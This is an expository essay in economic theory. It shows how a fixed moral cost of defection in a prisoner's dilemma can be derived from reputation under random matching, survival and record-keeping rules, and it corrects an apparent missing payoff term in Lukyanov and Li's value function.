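# How Reputation Can Replace a Moral Cost of Defection in Repeated Games with Changing Partners

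## The one-shot game and the moral cost to be explained

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists use it as a standard model of exchanges that depend on trust, such as a sale in which the supplier could ship poor goods and the client could refuse to pay. If the players care only about their own payoffs and meet once, both should defect. People often cooperate anyway, and theorists have offered several reasons. One is that exploiting a decent partner feels bad, which a modeller can express by subtracting a fixed "moral cost" from the exploiter's payoff. Another is that exploiters get a bad name and lose business later. Under some conditions, the prospect of losing business can sustain cooperation without a moral cost, even if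 the same two people never meet twice, because future partners would refuse to deal with a known cheat.

*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) assumes a moral cost of this kind and studies whether players cooperate more when each knows how far the other trusts them. It sketches how reputation might generate the cost only in a short discussion near the end. Its one-shot game is the right place to start because it shows what a reputational substitute would have to do.

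### Payoffs, types and the cutoff

Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. Each player's own payoffs are as follows.

| Player's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −ℓ |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Defecting beats cooperating against a cooperator because the temptation payoff b exceeds 1, and against a defector because the exploitation loss ℓ is positive. Lukyanov and Li draw each player's ℓ at random from a known distribution between zero and some maximum, and players see only their own draw. They do this partly for convenience, because with private losses almost every player has a single best action, so the analysis doesn't need players who randomise.

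Players come in two types. In the one-shot game, an honest player always cooperates, whatever the payoffs; game theorists call this a commitment type. A strategic player picks the action with the higher expected payoff. Players cannot see a partner's type, so each assigns a probability π that the partner is honest. In the simplest case, π is the share of honest players in the population. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), a later paper by the same two economists, adds an exception to the honest rule: honest players defect against a partner whose record shows that they exploited a cooperator.

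The moral cost m applies only when a strategic player defects against an honest partner. The defector then receives b − m instead of b. Defecting against a strategic partner who cooperates still yields the full b.

Let p be the chance that a strategic partner cooperates. A strategic player who cooperates then expects

π + (1 − π)p − (1 − π)(1 − p)ℓ.

The first two terms are the payoff of 1 from meeting an honest partner or a cooperating strategic one. The last is the loss from meeting a strategic partner who defects. A strategic player who defects expects

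π(b − m) + (1 − π)pb,

since defecting against a defector pays nothing. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the net advantage of cooperating:

π(1 + m − b) − (1 − π)p(b − 1) − (1 − π)(1 − p)ℓ.

Only the last term contains ℓ, and it falls steadily as ℓ rises. A player with a small exploitation loss may therefore cooperate while a player with a large one defects, and never the other way round. Setting the advantage to zero and solving for ℓ gives the cutoff x, the exploitation loss up to which a strategic player cooperates:

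x = [π(1 + m − b) − (1 − π)p(b − 1)] / [(1 − π)(1 − p)].

The formula applies when π and p are both below 1. Every strategic player defects if the result is negative and cooperates if it is above the largest possible loss.

Lukyanov and Li assume that m exceeds b − 1. A strategic player who is certain that the partner is honest gets 1 from cooperating and b − m from defecting, so cooperating is better only if m is greater than b − 1. If b = 3 and m = 1.5, for example, defecting gives 1.5. The first term of the advantage is then negative like the others, and strategic players defect at every π. A moral cost below b − 1 therefore lowers the payoff from defecting without changing anyone's behavior. Any future loss that replaces m must also outweigh the immediate gain of b − 1 from defecting.

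If π is zero, the term containing m disappears and strategic players defect however large m is. In this model, strategic players refrain from defecting only because they might be facing someone honest.

### A worked case

Take b = 3 and m = 9, and suppose first that strategic partners all cooperate, so that p = 1. A cooperator is then never exploited, so ℓ doesn't affect the comparison. Cooperating yields 1 for certain. Defecting yields −6 against an honest partner and 3 against a strategic one, or 3 − 9π on average. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when π is at least 2/9, or about 22 per cent. In general, defecting yields an extra b − 1 against either type of partner but incurs the moral cost m with probability π, so cooperating is at least as good when π is at least (b − 1)/m.

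When some strategic partners defect, the answer depends on ℓ as well. The cutoffs below again use b = 3 and m = 9.

| Probability that the partner is honest (π) | Cutoff if no strategic partner cooperates (p = 0) | Cutoff if half of them cooperate (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | below zero: all defect |
| 2/9 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 |

More cooperation by other strategic players discourages cooperation in the first row and encourages it in the last. This happens because a rise in p replaces some defecting partners, against whom a player loses ℓ by cooperating, with cooperating partners, against whom the player gives up b − 1, here 2. The rise therefore makes cooperation more attractive to a player whose ℓ is above 2 and less attractive to one whose ℓ is below 2. At π = 2/9 the marginal player has an ℓ of exactly 2, so the rise doesn't change that player's incentive to cooperate.

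In equilibrium, p must equal the share of strategic players whose losses fall below the cutoff x. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is x itself. If everyone also knows that π is 10 per cent, putting p = x into the cutoff formula gives the quadratic x² − 3x + 7/9 = 0. Its only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.29, so about 29 per cent of strategic players cooperate.

### What the moral cost has stood for

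Lukyanov and Li leave the meaning of m fairly open. One of their readings is guilt at betraying a partner's trust. In another, the players exchange assurances before they play, and neither knows whether the other regards these as binding. Breaking an agreement that the other side took seriously is then costly, for instance because the injured partner goes to court. That kind of cost is some way from morality in the ordinary sense, since a lawsuit is not a feeling.

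Guilt and promise-keeping are also different motives, and experimenters have tried to separate them. A person averse to guilt dislikes disappointing someone's expectations, while a promise-keeper dislikes breaking their word even if nobody expected them to keep it. Heller and Sturrock (2019), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model the second motive. Their players make non-binding promises about how much effort they will put into a joint project, and may suffer psychologically if they break them.

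The promise reading seems to fit the one-shot game better than the guilt reading. It gives some reason why m should apply only when the partner is honest, since the honest partner could be the one who took the agreement as binding. Guilt about exploiting a cooperator would not obviously be limited to honest partners, because a strategic partner who cooperated and got −ℓ has been let down just as badly.

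The idea of the honest type comes from the economist Robert Frank. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked which tastes a self-interested person would want to have, and argued that a conscience can benefit the person who has it. His example is blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush is valuable wherever people need to trust one another.

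*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese-language review of Frank's article, sets out his argument step by step using a one-off joint venture. Two parties can each honour the deal or cheat, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring costs too much and they will not deal again, so nobody can punish a cheat. An honest party is one who still would not cheat, because the guilt would be too unpleasant. But a conscience that nobody can detect attracts no partners. Frank therefore supposes that honesty shows, imperfectly, in signs that are hard to fake, such as posture, tone of voice and facial expression. People pair off with partners whose signs look about as good as their own, and anyone in doubt can choose a safer arrangement that needs no trust but pays less than honest cooperation.

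When honest people are rare, the few whose signs no cheat can match find one another and earn the full gains from cooperation. Everyone else settles for the safe arrangement, so honest people do better on average. When cheats are rare, people generally trust one another, and a cheat can usually find an honest partner to exploit. Cheats then do better on average if the signs of the two types overlap enough. Because each type does better when it is rare, neither drives out the other.

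This gives some support to models that assume a mixed population, as both papers by Lukyanov and Li do. It is not quite a theory of m, however. In Frank's account, conscience makes people honest. In the one-shot game, honest players follow their rule without needing that motive, and m falls on strategic players when they meet an honest one. Strategic players also cannot see signs of honesty such as blushing, so they must rely on the probability π alone.

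### Why derive it

An assumed m can explain too much. In the earlier case with b = 3, π at 10 per cent and losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 4 per cent of strategic players cooperate if m is 3, 29 per cent if m is 9, and all of them if m is 20. Every rate in between corresponds to some value of m, so a modeller who observes half of the strategic players cooperating can set m at 13.25 and report a perfect fit. In an illustration of their own, Lukyanov and Li combine b = 3 with m = 50, which brings the critical probability (b − 1)/m down to 4 per cent, but nothing in the game justifies choosing 50 over 9.

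The cost is also hard to observe. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* points out that honest people keep their agreements because of the cost of breaking them, so they never incur it. Their behaviour shows that the cost was large enough to deter them, but reveals little about how large it was.

Economists have long complained about explanations of this form. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, held that appeals to differing or shifting tastes had been "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures". They proposed holding tastes fixed and looking for changes in prices and incomes, broadly understood. One of their examples is a listener who wants more good music the more they hear. The usual explanation is that the listener's taste has changed, but Stigler and Becker argue that listening builds skill, which lowers the effective price of enjoying music. Both accounts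 explain the behaviour, but theirs also yields predictions that can be tested, for instance about how listening should vary with age and education. They admitted that their approach could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its results.

Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, applied similar reasoning to people's concern for rank. In his view, the claim that people pursue their own interest rules nothing out if the modeller is free to decide what that interest is. He prefers to derive social concerns from ordinary ones. In a model he built with Harold Cole and George Mailath, people care only about their own consumption and their children's, but the wealthiest women marry the wealthiest men, so people save partly to outrank their rivals. An observer who overlooked the marriage market would conclude that they valued rank for its own sake.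 The same argument applies to m, with the partner's welfare in place of rank and the search for future trading partners in place of the marriage market.

People may, however, really feel guilt. Postlewaite himself finds it compelling that evolution has given humans some direct concern for rank, and one could say the same of guilt. If so, deriving the whole of m from future payoffs would explain away something real. The objection that an assumed cost is a fudge also applies only when modellers choose m afresh for each set of facts. A value of m estimated in one setting and held fixed in another gives predictions that can fail.

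Postlewaite offers a sensible test of when a derived concern may be taken as given. Economists can analyse the demand for hamburgers without discussing neurons, as long as the link between hamburgers and pleasure stays the same across the cases they compare. By that test, a fixed m looks fine for guilt but doubtful for reputation, precisely in the application that Lukyanov and Li had in mind. The value of a good reputation depends on how many future partners will cooperate with its owner, which depends on π. An analyst who raises π while holding m constant is therefore changing one determinant of the reputational cost while assuming that the cost stays the same.

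### Tools for a game that goes on

Deriving m from reputation requires a repeated game, in which players face the same game every period and can respond to what happened earlier. If two players with b = 3 cooperate until one of them defects, and both defect from then on, the defector gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later period.

Under random matching, each player draws a new partner from a large population every period. A player whose partner defects then has no chance to retaliate, so someone else has to. A builder who cheats one household moves on to another, which can respond only if it has heard about the first job.

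The effective discount factor δ converts next period's payoff into its present value. It equals time preference multiplied by the probability of surviving to collect the payoff. A player who values next period's payoffs at 95 per cent of today's, and who has an 80 per cent chance of still being in the game, has a δ of 0.76. An income of 1 per period starting now is then worth 1/(1 − 0.76), or about 4.17. Stigler and Becker distrusted time preference as one more convenient taste, and thought that using stable preferences consistently implied a discount rate of zero. The chance of survival is a fact about the player's circumstances, so a moral cost derived mainly from survival is less open to their objection than one derived from time preference.

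The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses the value of a position as the best available sum of today's payoff and the discounted value of the position that follows. Take a player with a clean record, meaning one that shows no punishable defection, and suppose that every partner cooperates with clean players and defects against stained ones. The value V of the clean record satisfies

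V = max{1 + δV, b}.

The first entry is the payoff from cooperating and staying clean. The second is the payoff from defecting, which brings b today and nothing afterwards. V appears on both sides, so the player has to find a value that satisfies the equation rather than add up a list of payoffs. With b = 3 and δ = 0.76, V = 3 fails because cooperating would then be worth 1 + 0.76 × 3 = 3.28, which is more than 3. The solution is V ≈ 4.17. The player cooperates because δV, about 3.17, exceeds b − 1, the same condition that m had to meet in the one-shot game. Lukyanov and Li's recursive equation has the same form, with uncertainty about the partner added.

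In a long game, a player can depart from a strategy in countless ways, such as defecting every third period or defecting twice and then cooperating again. The one-shot deviation test makes it unnecessary to check them all. If, in every situation the game might reach, no player can gain by departing from the strategy once and then returning to it, then no player can gain from a longer departure either. Discounting extends this result to games without a final period because it makes payoffs far in the future too small to matter. When players have private information, the test takes their beliefs as given, and the analyst has to justify those beliefs separately.

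In the example, a clean player who defects once gets 3 instead of 4.17. A stained player, against whom everyone defects, would lose ℓ by cooperating once and would remain stained. The strategy therefore passes the test in both situations. Universal defection also passes, because a player who cooperates once in a population of defectors loses ℓ and gains nothing later, so the test doesn't determine which of the two a population will end up playing.

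## Choosing the matching, survival and record-keeping rules

The Bellman example assumed that a clean player always found another partner, that the chance of leaving the game never changed, and that every later partner knew about a defection. Each assumption affects how much a defector loses, so a modeller has to settle all three before writing the equation.

### Who meets whom

In a fixed pair, the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next period even if nobody else hears about it. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed outside probability that the same two players meet again as the standard assumption in repeated games. This assumption suits a supplier with only one possible client. A reputational account of m, however, concerns the loss of dealings with everybody else, and a defector in a fixed pair loses only one relationship.

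People can also often leave a partner. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) studies pairs that either member can end, after which both draw new partners who know nothing about their past. Cooperation from the first meeting cannot then be an equilibrium, because a player could exploit a partner, leave, and exploit the next one, earning b every period. New relationships have to be worth less than old ones, for example because new partners defect for a while before they start to cooperate.

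Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, gives a condition for how long they must wait. If players survive each period with probability s, and partners always die together, the number of waiting periods T must satisfy

s^(T+1) ≤ s − (1 − s)(b − 1).

With b = 3 and s = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.4. Three periods of defection are slightly too few, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, so new partners must defect for four. Only 41 per cent of players survive until cooperation begins. Strangers who can read each other's records don't need this delay, because leaving a partner doesn't erase a record of cheating.

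Randomly matched players in a small group can also sustain cooperation without records. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone, a strategy Wolitzky traces to the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison. A single defection spreads through the group until it comes back to the person who started it. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so patient players can keep cooperating in fairly large groups even if they never recognise one another.

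The arrangement depends on nearly everyone being willing to cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, prove that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups if some players never cooperate, under a mild condition on how the number of such players varies. A community can avoid this by splitting into smaller groups, but its members then lose some gains from trade. The one-shot game suggests that the problem would be severe here. In its worked case with π at 10 per cent, about 71 per cent of strategic players defected because their exploitation losses were too high. If a similar share defected in the first period of a repeated game, the contagion would start at once. It would also punish bystanders along with the cheat, so it would be a poor substitute for the moral cost m, which falls only on the defector.

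Letting players recognise each other is of limited help in a large group. Someone in a group of 1,000 who meets one partner per period needs roughly a thousand periods to check on everybody, and by then any punishment comes too late to matter. Gossip avoids this delay, as Wolitzky points out, because a single conversation can cover the standing of the whole group, although gossip of that sort is already a record.

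A very large population with random matching is the natural choice for deriving m. Nobody expects to meet a victim again, or anyone the victim has dealt with, so only what future partners can look up can deter a strategic player. This choice is also convenient because one player's defection has no noticeable effect on the population, so that player can treat the share of honest partners and the behaviour of strategic ones as fixed when deciding what to do.

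But average payoffs can be lower in a large population than in a fixed pair. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, compare the two when joint efforts sometimes fail through bad luck. Partners see only each other's past successes and failures. If nine in ten efforts succeed when both cooperate, and b is 1.2, the best average payoff is about 0.98 in a fixed pair and 0.94 in the community. If b is 1.4, the figures are 0.96 and 0.83. If b is above 2, the community cannot cooperate. These results assume that players look far enough ahead, and that two partners never settle for an equilibrium when another would be better for both.

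The community does worse because players defect against someone with a bad history and the match then counts as a failure for both, so bad luck spreads from one player's record to another's. If players can instead refuse a match without harming their own records, the community's payoff at b = 1.4 rises from 0.83 to about 0.91. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that large communities are relatively good at supporting low-stakes dealings, provided that they have some other advantage such as specialisation, while fixed pairs suit dealings with high stakes or a lot of noise. Their limit at b = 2 also implies that a record showing only that something went wrong, and not who defected, would be too crude to support cooperation in the running example, where b is 3.

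### How long players last

The discount factor is δ = βs, where β reflects time preference and s is the probability that a player survives each period. A player's expected lifespan is 1/(1 − s) periods, counting the first, or five periods when s = 0.8.

The earlier δ of 0.76 came from β = 0.95 and s = 0.8, but swapping the two values gives the same δ. A player who faces the same partners and payoffs in both cases has the same incentive to keep a clean record. But players live 5 periods on average when s = 0.8 and 20 when s = 0.95, so newcomers make up a fifth of the first population and a twentieth of the second. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, keeps β and s separate because they have different effects. For example, if players can erase marks from their records, very long expected lives destroy cooperation even though they raise δ.

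Many models, including Lukyanov and Li's sketch of a repeated game, set β to 1 and discount future payoffs only by the probability of survival. This is sensible for deriving m because it removes one taste, impatience, from the model. But if the players are firms that discount profits at a market interest rate, β should reflect that rate.

Another advantage of a constant risk of exit is that no player ever reaches a known last period. Suppose all players are strategic and everyone leaves after exactly ten periods. In the tenth period, players defect because their records can no longer affect how anyone treats them later. Everyone expects this whatever a player's record, so a clean record brings no benefit in the tenth period and players have no reason to protect it in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so players defect in all ten.

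This argument can fail if some players are honest, because they may keep cooperating with clean partners and refuse to cooperate with stained ones. Reputation can therefore matter in Li and Lukyanov's model, where players live for two periods. Only a young player has a later match to protect, so young and old players face different problems.

With a constant s, a player's expected remaining time in the game does not depend on age. At s = 0.8, a player who has survived twenty periods expects to play five periods, counting the current one, just as a newcomer does. The modeller can therefore use a single value for a clean record instead of a separate value for every age. The assumption does not fit people approaching a fixed retirement date well, and we should expect reputation to weaken as that date nears.

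### Why a public record can outlast a pair

A fixed pair lasts into the next period only if both members survive, which happens with probability s². Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara calculate the length of a match this way. At s = 0.8, a player lives for 5 periods on average, but a pair lasts only 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. A public record, however, affects the defector for as long as the defector survives, even if the victim has gone.

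The choice of rules can decide whether players cooperate. With b = 3, deterring defection requires an effective discount factor of at least 2/3 if a defector loses all later cooperation. Let β = 1 and s = 0.8, and suppose a broken pair earns nothing afterwards.

| | Chance that the punishment is still possible next period | Gain from defecting now | Expected future loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 0.64 | 2 | 1.78 |
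| Public record | 0.80 | 2 | 4 |

With an expected lifespan of 3 periods, the public record deters defection but the fixed pair does not. A fixed pair would deter it only if s were at least 0.816, which means an expected lifespan of about 5.4 periods.

The result would be the same if survivors of a broken pair found new partners who knew nothing about them, instead of earning nothing. Once the old partner had died, a player who had defected would have the same prospects as one who had cooperated, so a player would still lose only 1.78 by defecting. The result would change if the new partners learned of the defection, but then the players would have a public record.

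### What leaves a mark

The simplest record marks every defection, as in image scoring, which the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that a person's score rises by one point for each act of help and falls by one for each refusal, and others help only those with a positive score. An observer needs to know only what the person did. The drawback is that someone who refuses to help a known cheat also loses a point.

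A second possibility is to mark only defections against a partner who cooperated, so the observer must see both players' actions. A third is to mark only defections against honest partners. The rules differ a great deal in how often a defection is marked. The last column of the table below uses the worked case from the one-shot game, with π at 10 per cent and about 29 per cent of strategic players cooperating.

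| A defection leaves a stain if | What the observer must know | Chance that a defection leaves a stain |
|---|---|---|
| It happens at all | The defector's action | 100% |
| The partner cooperated | Both players' actions | 36% |
| The partner was honest | The defector's action and the partner's type | 10% |

Lukyanov and Li choose the honest-partner rule. In their sketch, a record is clean if its owner has never defected against an honest partner. This closely matches m, which also applied only when the partner was honest. But it is hard to see how anyone could apply the rule, because an honest partner and a strategic partner who cooperates do the same thing, and in the example only 28 per cent of the partners who cooperate are honest.

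An observer would need some other evidence, such as a court's finding about who had taken an agreement as binding. The victim's later behaviour is not always enough, because although a victim who later exploits a cooperator must be strategic, one who never does may also be a strategic player with a small exploitation loss.

The rule also has the awkward side effect that a stain proves the victim was honest, since only defections against honest partners leave stains. Anyone who knew which defection had caused the stain could deal with that victim in complete confidence. Lukyanov and Li assume that players do not know about past defections against their partners, and they treat such information as irrelevant, but it would be very relevant under their marking rule.

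Marking defections against any cooperator avoids these problems, and Li and Lukyanov's later model has a record of this kind. But this rule changes what is being derived. The moral cost m had no effect at π = 0, because there were no honest players to exploit. Under the any-cooperator rule, a player who exploits a strategic cooperator also gets a stain, so reputation may deter defection even when there are no honest players.

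*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) independently supports marking only defections against cooperators. It studies very patient players who see a few of their partner's past dealings, in a population where a few people have fixed habits. With b = 3, the exploitation loss, which is the same for everyone, must exceed 1 for mutual cooperation to be the best joint outcome. If players see only their partner's own actions, full cooperation is possible when the loss is above 2. If they see both sides' actions, the loss must be above 3. If they see only what the partner did to cooperators, full cooperation is possible at any loss above 1.

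Players do worse when they see more because they cannot help drawing conclusions from what they see. Someone who defected against a defector may look likely to defect again, even if the defection was a punishment, so partners defect first to protect themselves. Hiding defections against defectors removes this reason to defect first.

A more demanding kind of rule takes the partner's reputation into account. Under stern-judging, people earn a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing someone bad, and a bad one by refusing someone good or helping someone bad. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in an evolutionary model. It gives everyone a reason to shun cheats, but the observer must know the partner's reputation at the time of the encounter.

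### Who sees the mark, and for how long

In the simplest case, every later partner sees a player's full record. Heller and Mohlin let partners see only a small sample of it, which is often more realistic but makes reputation a weaker deterrent. A partner who checks two of someone's last twenty dealings at random has a one in ten chance of finding a single defection, but a much better chance of catching a habitual cheat.

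Li and Lukyanov's record holds a single bit, which only the next partner sees. That covers a player's whole future in a two-period life, but would cover very little of a longer one. With β = 1, s = 0.8 and b = 3, a player gains 2 by defecting and loses at most 0.8 from one period without cooperation. A bad record that lasts three periods raises the loss to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, which is still slightly less than the gain. It must last at least four periods to deter defection, even if every partner sees it and a player with a clean record can always count on cooperation.

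How a record expires matters too. Wolitzky describes work by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas on lenders who can see whether a borrower defaulted in each of the last several periods. If the record covers five periods, a borrower whose only default was exactly five periods ago is about to have a clean record, and so has the same reason to repay as anyone else. Lenders therefore lend to that borrower, which shortens the punishment to four periods. The same then happens to borrowers who defaulted four periods ago, and so on until there is no punishment left. Lending recovers if lenders learn only whether a borrower defaulted at some point in the last five periods, because they can no longer tell whose records are about to clear.

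### A standard framework

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) offers a framework that covers most of these choices, with a very large population, random matching, overlapping generations and limited records. Fudenberg and Wolitzky adapt it for their comparison with fixed pairs, and Pei's model has a similar structure.

In the framework, each player survives to the next period with a constant probability, and newcomers replace those who leave. Players have no time preference, so β = 1. All newcomers start with the same record. When two players meet, each sees only the other's record, and both then choose their actions. An update rule turns each player's old record into a new one, possibly with errors.

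Clark and colleagues classify update rules by the information they use. A first-order rule uses only the player's own record and action, as when eBay users rate a partner without knowing how that partner's previous partners behaved. A second-order rule also uses the current partner's action. Clark and colleagues regard Airbnb as close to second-order, since its users can also look up the feedback that someone left for others. An interdependent rule may also use the partner's record, as stern-judging does. Lukyanov and Li's honest-partner rule doesn't fit any of these categories because it depends on the partner's type, which is neither an action nor a record.

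The game has no starting date, and the analysis looks for a steady state, in which the share of players with each record stays the same from one period to the next. Suppose that 5 per cent of clean players get a permanent stain each period, whether by choice or by mistake. The clean players next period are the newcomers plus the clean players who survive without a stain, so the steady share of clean players, c, satisfies

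c = (1 − s) + 0.95sc.

About 83 per cent of players are clean at s = 0.8, but only 51 per cent are at s = 0.95, because players who live longer have more time to pick up a stain. The two populations with these survival rates have the same δ of 0.76, so the chance of meeting a clean partner can differ greatly even when discount factors are equal.

In a full model, the 5 per cent would depend on how players behave. Players decide whether to stay clean partly based on how many clean partners they expect to meet, and in equilibrium that number must match the one their decisions produce. Clark and colleagues prove that a steady state exists for first-order and second-order rules, but the same strategy can have more than one.

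The main alternative, according to Wolitzky, is a population in which everyone starts together and lives forever. This removes the need to account for entry and exit, but in one well-known model of this type, cooperation eventually dies out if players make errors. In a steady state, newcomers help to prevent this by continually bringing in clean records.

To derive m, a modeller still has to add honest players and private exploitation losses to the framework. Lukyanov and Li's model has both, but its players never meet anyone older than themselves. That describes people who were present when the game began. In a steady state with s = 0.8, however, a newcomer has a 33 per cent chance of meeting someone who has already survived at least five periods. The model's equation also lets beliefs depend on the partner's age, so players must be able to observe it. Pei's players see records but not ages,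 which is simpler but loses the extra reassurance that a long clean history might give.

### What to specify

The choices in the right-hand column keep the algebra simple and are a reasonable place to start.

| What the modeller must specify | Simple choice |
|---|---|
| Population and matching | A very large population, with a new random partner every period |
| Types and private information | A share π of newcomers are honest; each player knows only their own type and exploitation loss |
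| Time preference (β) | 1 |
| Survival (s) | The same at every age |
| Newcomers | As many as the players who leave, all with clean records |
| Start of the game | None; the population is in a steady state |
| What leaves a stain | Defecting against a partner who cooperated |
| Who sees the stain | Every later partner, before choosing an action |
| How long the stain lasts | Until its owner leaves the game |
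| What else partners see | Nothing, including age and past partners |
| How players shun | By defecting; if they can refuse to deal, the payoff from refusing and its effect on both records |
| Errors | None at first |

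## Writing the value function and reading off the cost

After settling the matching, survival and record-keeping rules, a modeller writes the value function. Lukyanov and Li give one as equation 5.3 of their article, but it needs one correction before it yields a moral cost. In their motivating example, soldiers who harm civilians may face retribution if the abuses become public, so they have a reason for restraint even if they feel no guilt.

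### Equation 5.3, term by term

Take a strategic player with a clean record who meets a partner whose record is also clean. As in the one-shot game, π is the probability that the partner is honest, and p is the probability that a strategic partner cooperates. V is the value of the player's clean record now, and V′ is its value next period. In this notation, equation 5.3 in the accepted manuscript is

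V = max{π + (1 − π)p − (1 − π)(1 − p)ℓ + δV′, (1 − π)pb + δ(1 − π)V′}.

The original also has subscripts for the ages of the two players, which become relevant further on.

The first entry in the brackets is the value of cooperating. Its first three terms are the expected payoff from cooperating in the one-shot game. A cooperator's record stays clean even if the partner defects, so the player also keeps all of δV′.

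The second entry is the value of defecting. With probability (1 − π)p, the partner is a strategic player who cooperates, and exploiting that partner yields b. Under Lukyanov and Li's marking rule, only a defection against an honest partner marks a player's record. The defector therefore keeps a clean record with probability 1 − π, so the last term is δ(1 − π)V′ rather than δV′.

With probability π the partner is honest, and the defector gets a stain. The equation assumes that every later partner defects against a stained player, who therefore earns zero from then on.

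### The missing gain

An honest partner cooperates, so a player who defects against one earns b on the spot. The value of defecting should therefore include πb, and in equation 5.3 it does not. The corrected entry is

πb + (1 − π)pb + δ(1 − π)V′.

Omitting the gain looks like a slip. Lukyanov and Li include it in the one-shot game, where they write π(b − m) for the same event. They also state that players in the repeated version bear no explicit moral cost, so nothing in the model could have cancelled the gain.

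The error is easy to see when δ = 0, because a player who is certain to leave after this match has no reputation to protect. Let b = 3 and π = 0.7, and suppose all strategic partners cooperate. Cooperating then yields 1 and defecting yields 3, so the player does better by defecting, as in any single prisoner's dilemma with no moral cost. But the uncorrected equation gives defecting a value of only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which implies that the player would cooperate.

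The equation could hold if someone confiscated the gain, but Lukyanov and Li describe no such arrangement. For example, a sales platform might hold the buyer's money and return it if an honest buyer complains. A cheat would then earn nothing from that buyer and also get a stain. But the loss of b would then be a fine, which works even on people who do not care about their reputation.

Lukyanov and Li published the article in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* in January 2025. Georgy Lukyanov's publication list on RePEc, an online index of economics research, shows no separate correction. The accepted manuscript predates typesetting, though, and the authors may have restored the term in proof, so it is worth checking the typeset article before citing the equation. The article's main results do not depend on the equation, since they all take m as given.

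The same two economists, Li and Lukyanov, include the gain in their later work. In *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (2025), an early version of their two-period model, they count an immediate gain of b whenever a young player defects against an honest old one. They describe the model as endogenizing a moral cost of defection and note that cooperation unravels as δ approaches zero. In the revised version, they prove that no strategic player cooperates at δ = 0.

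They also warn against adding discounting to their model by replacing b with δb everywhere. This would discount the gain from exploiting an honest partner along with the future payoffs, even though the player collects that gain today. At δ = 0 the gain would disappear, so the shortcut leads to the same mistake as equation 5.3.

### From lost partners to a moral cost

The corrected equation gives the moral cost after one rearrangement. The value of defecting is

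πb + (1 − π)pb + (1 − π)δV′.

The last term equals δV′ − πδV′. Grouping the second part of it with πb gives

π(b − δV′) + (1 − π)pb + δV′.

The value of cooperating is

π + (1 − π)p − (1 − π)(1 − p)ℓ + δV′.

Both expressions end in δV′, so that term cannot affect the choice, and the player compares what is left. The remainder for cooperating is the one-shot payoff from cooperating. The remainder for defecting is π(b − δV′) + (1 − π)pb, while in the one-shot game it was π(b − m) + (1 − π)pb. The two are identical if

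m = δV′.

The endogenous moral cost is therefore δV′, the discounted value of the clean record the defector would have carried into the next period. A player who has no feelings about honest partners but stands to lose δV′ by defecting makes the same choice as a player with no future who feels a moral cost of m = δV′.

The same rearrangement of the uncorrected equation gives m = b + δV′. The extra b is the whole problem. Lukyanov and Li require m to exceed b − 1, and b + δV′ always does, even when the future is worth nothing. With the gain restored, the requirement becomes

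δV′ > b − 1,

which fails at δ = 0 and may or may not hold at higher values.

Everything that followed from m in the one-shot game now follows from δV′. The cutoff, for example, becomes

x = [π(1 + δV′ − b) − (1 − π)p(b − 1)] / [(1 − π)(1 − p)].

The two-period model provides a check. Its strategic old players always defect, so p = 0 for a young player. An old strategic player with a clean record exploits any young partner who cooperates. If a share q of young players cooperate with clean partners, the record is worth bq in old age. Li and Lukyanov's net advantage of cooperating for a young player is

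h(1 − b + δbq) − (1 − h)ℓ,

where h is the chance that a clean old partner is honest. The one-shot formula gives exactly this expression if p is zero, h replaces π, and m equals δbq.

The rearrangement assumes that a stained player earns zero. If a stained player could still expect a total of W, perhaps from work that needs no trust, a stain would cost only δ(V′ − W). With δ = 0.9, a clean record worth 10 and a fallback worth 3, the cost falls from 9 to 6.3. So the cost depends on how well people do with a bad record as well as with a clean one.

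### How long players must expect to last

The cost is easiest to calculate if all clean players cooperate. Nobody then acquires a stain, so a clean record reveals nothing about its owner and π stays equal to the honest share of the population. Every match pays 1, and the value of a clean record is the same in every period. It satisfies V = 1 + δV, so

V = 1/(1 − δ) and δV = δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9 the record is worth 10 and the cost of losing it is 9.

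Suppose players discount only for the risk of leaving the game. At δ = 0.9, a player then lasts ten periods on average, counting the present one. The cost of 9 is the loss of the nine later matches the player could expect, each worth 1. Reputation would therefore supply the moral cost of 9 in the one-shot worked case if the population cooperated fully and careers averaged ten periods. Careers would have to average 51 periods for reputation to supply the cost of 50 in Lukyanov and Li's own illustration. A modeller could defend either number with evidence on how long people stay in the trade.

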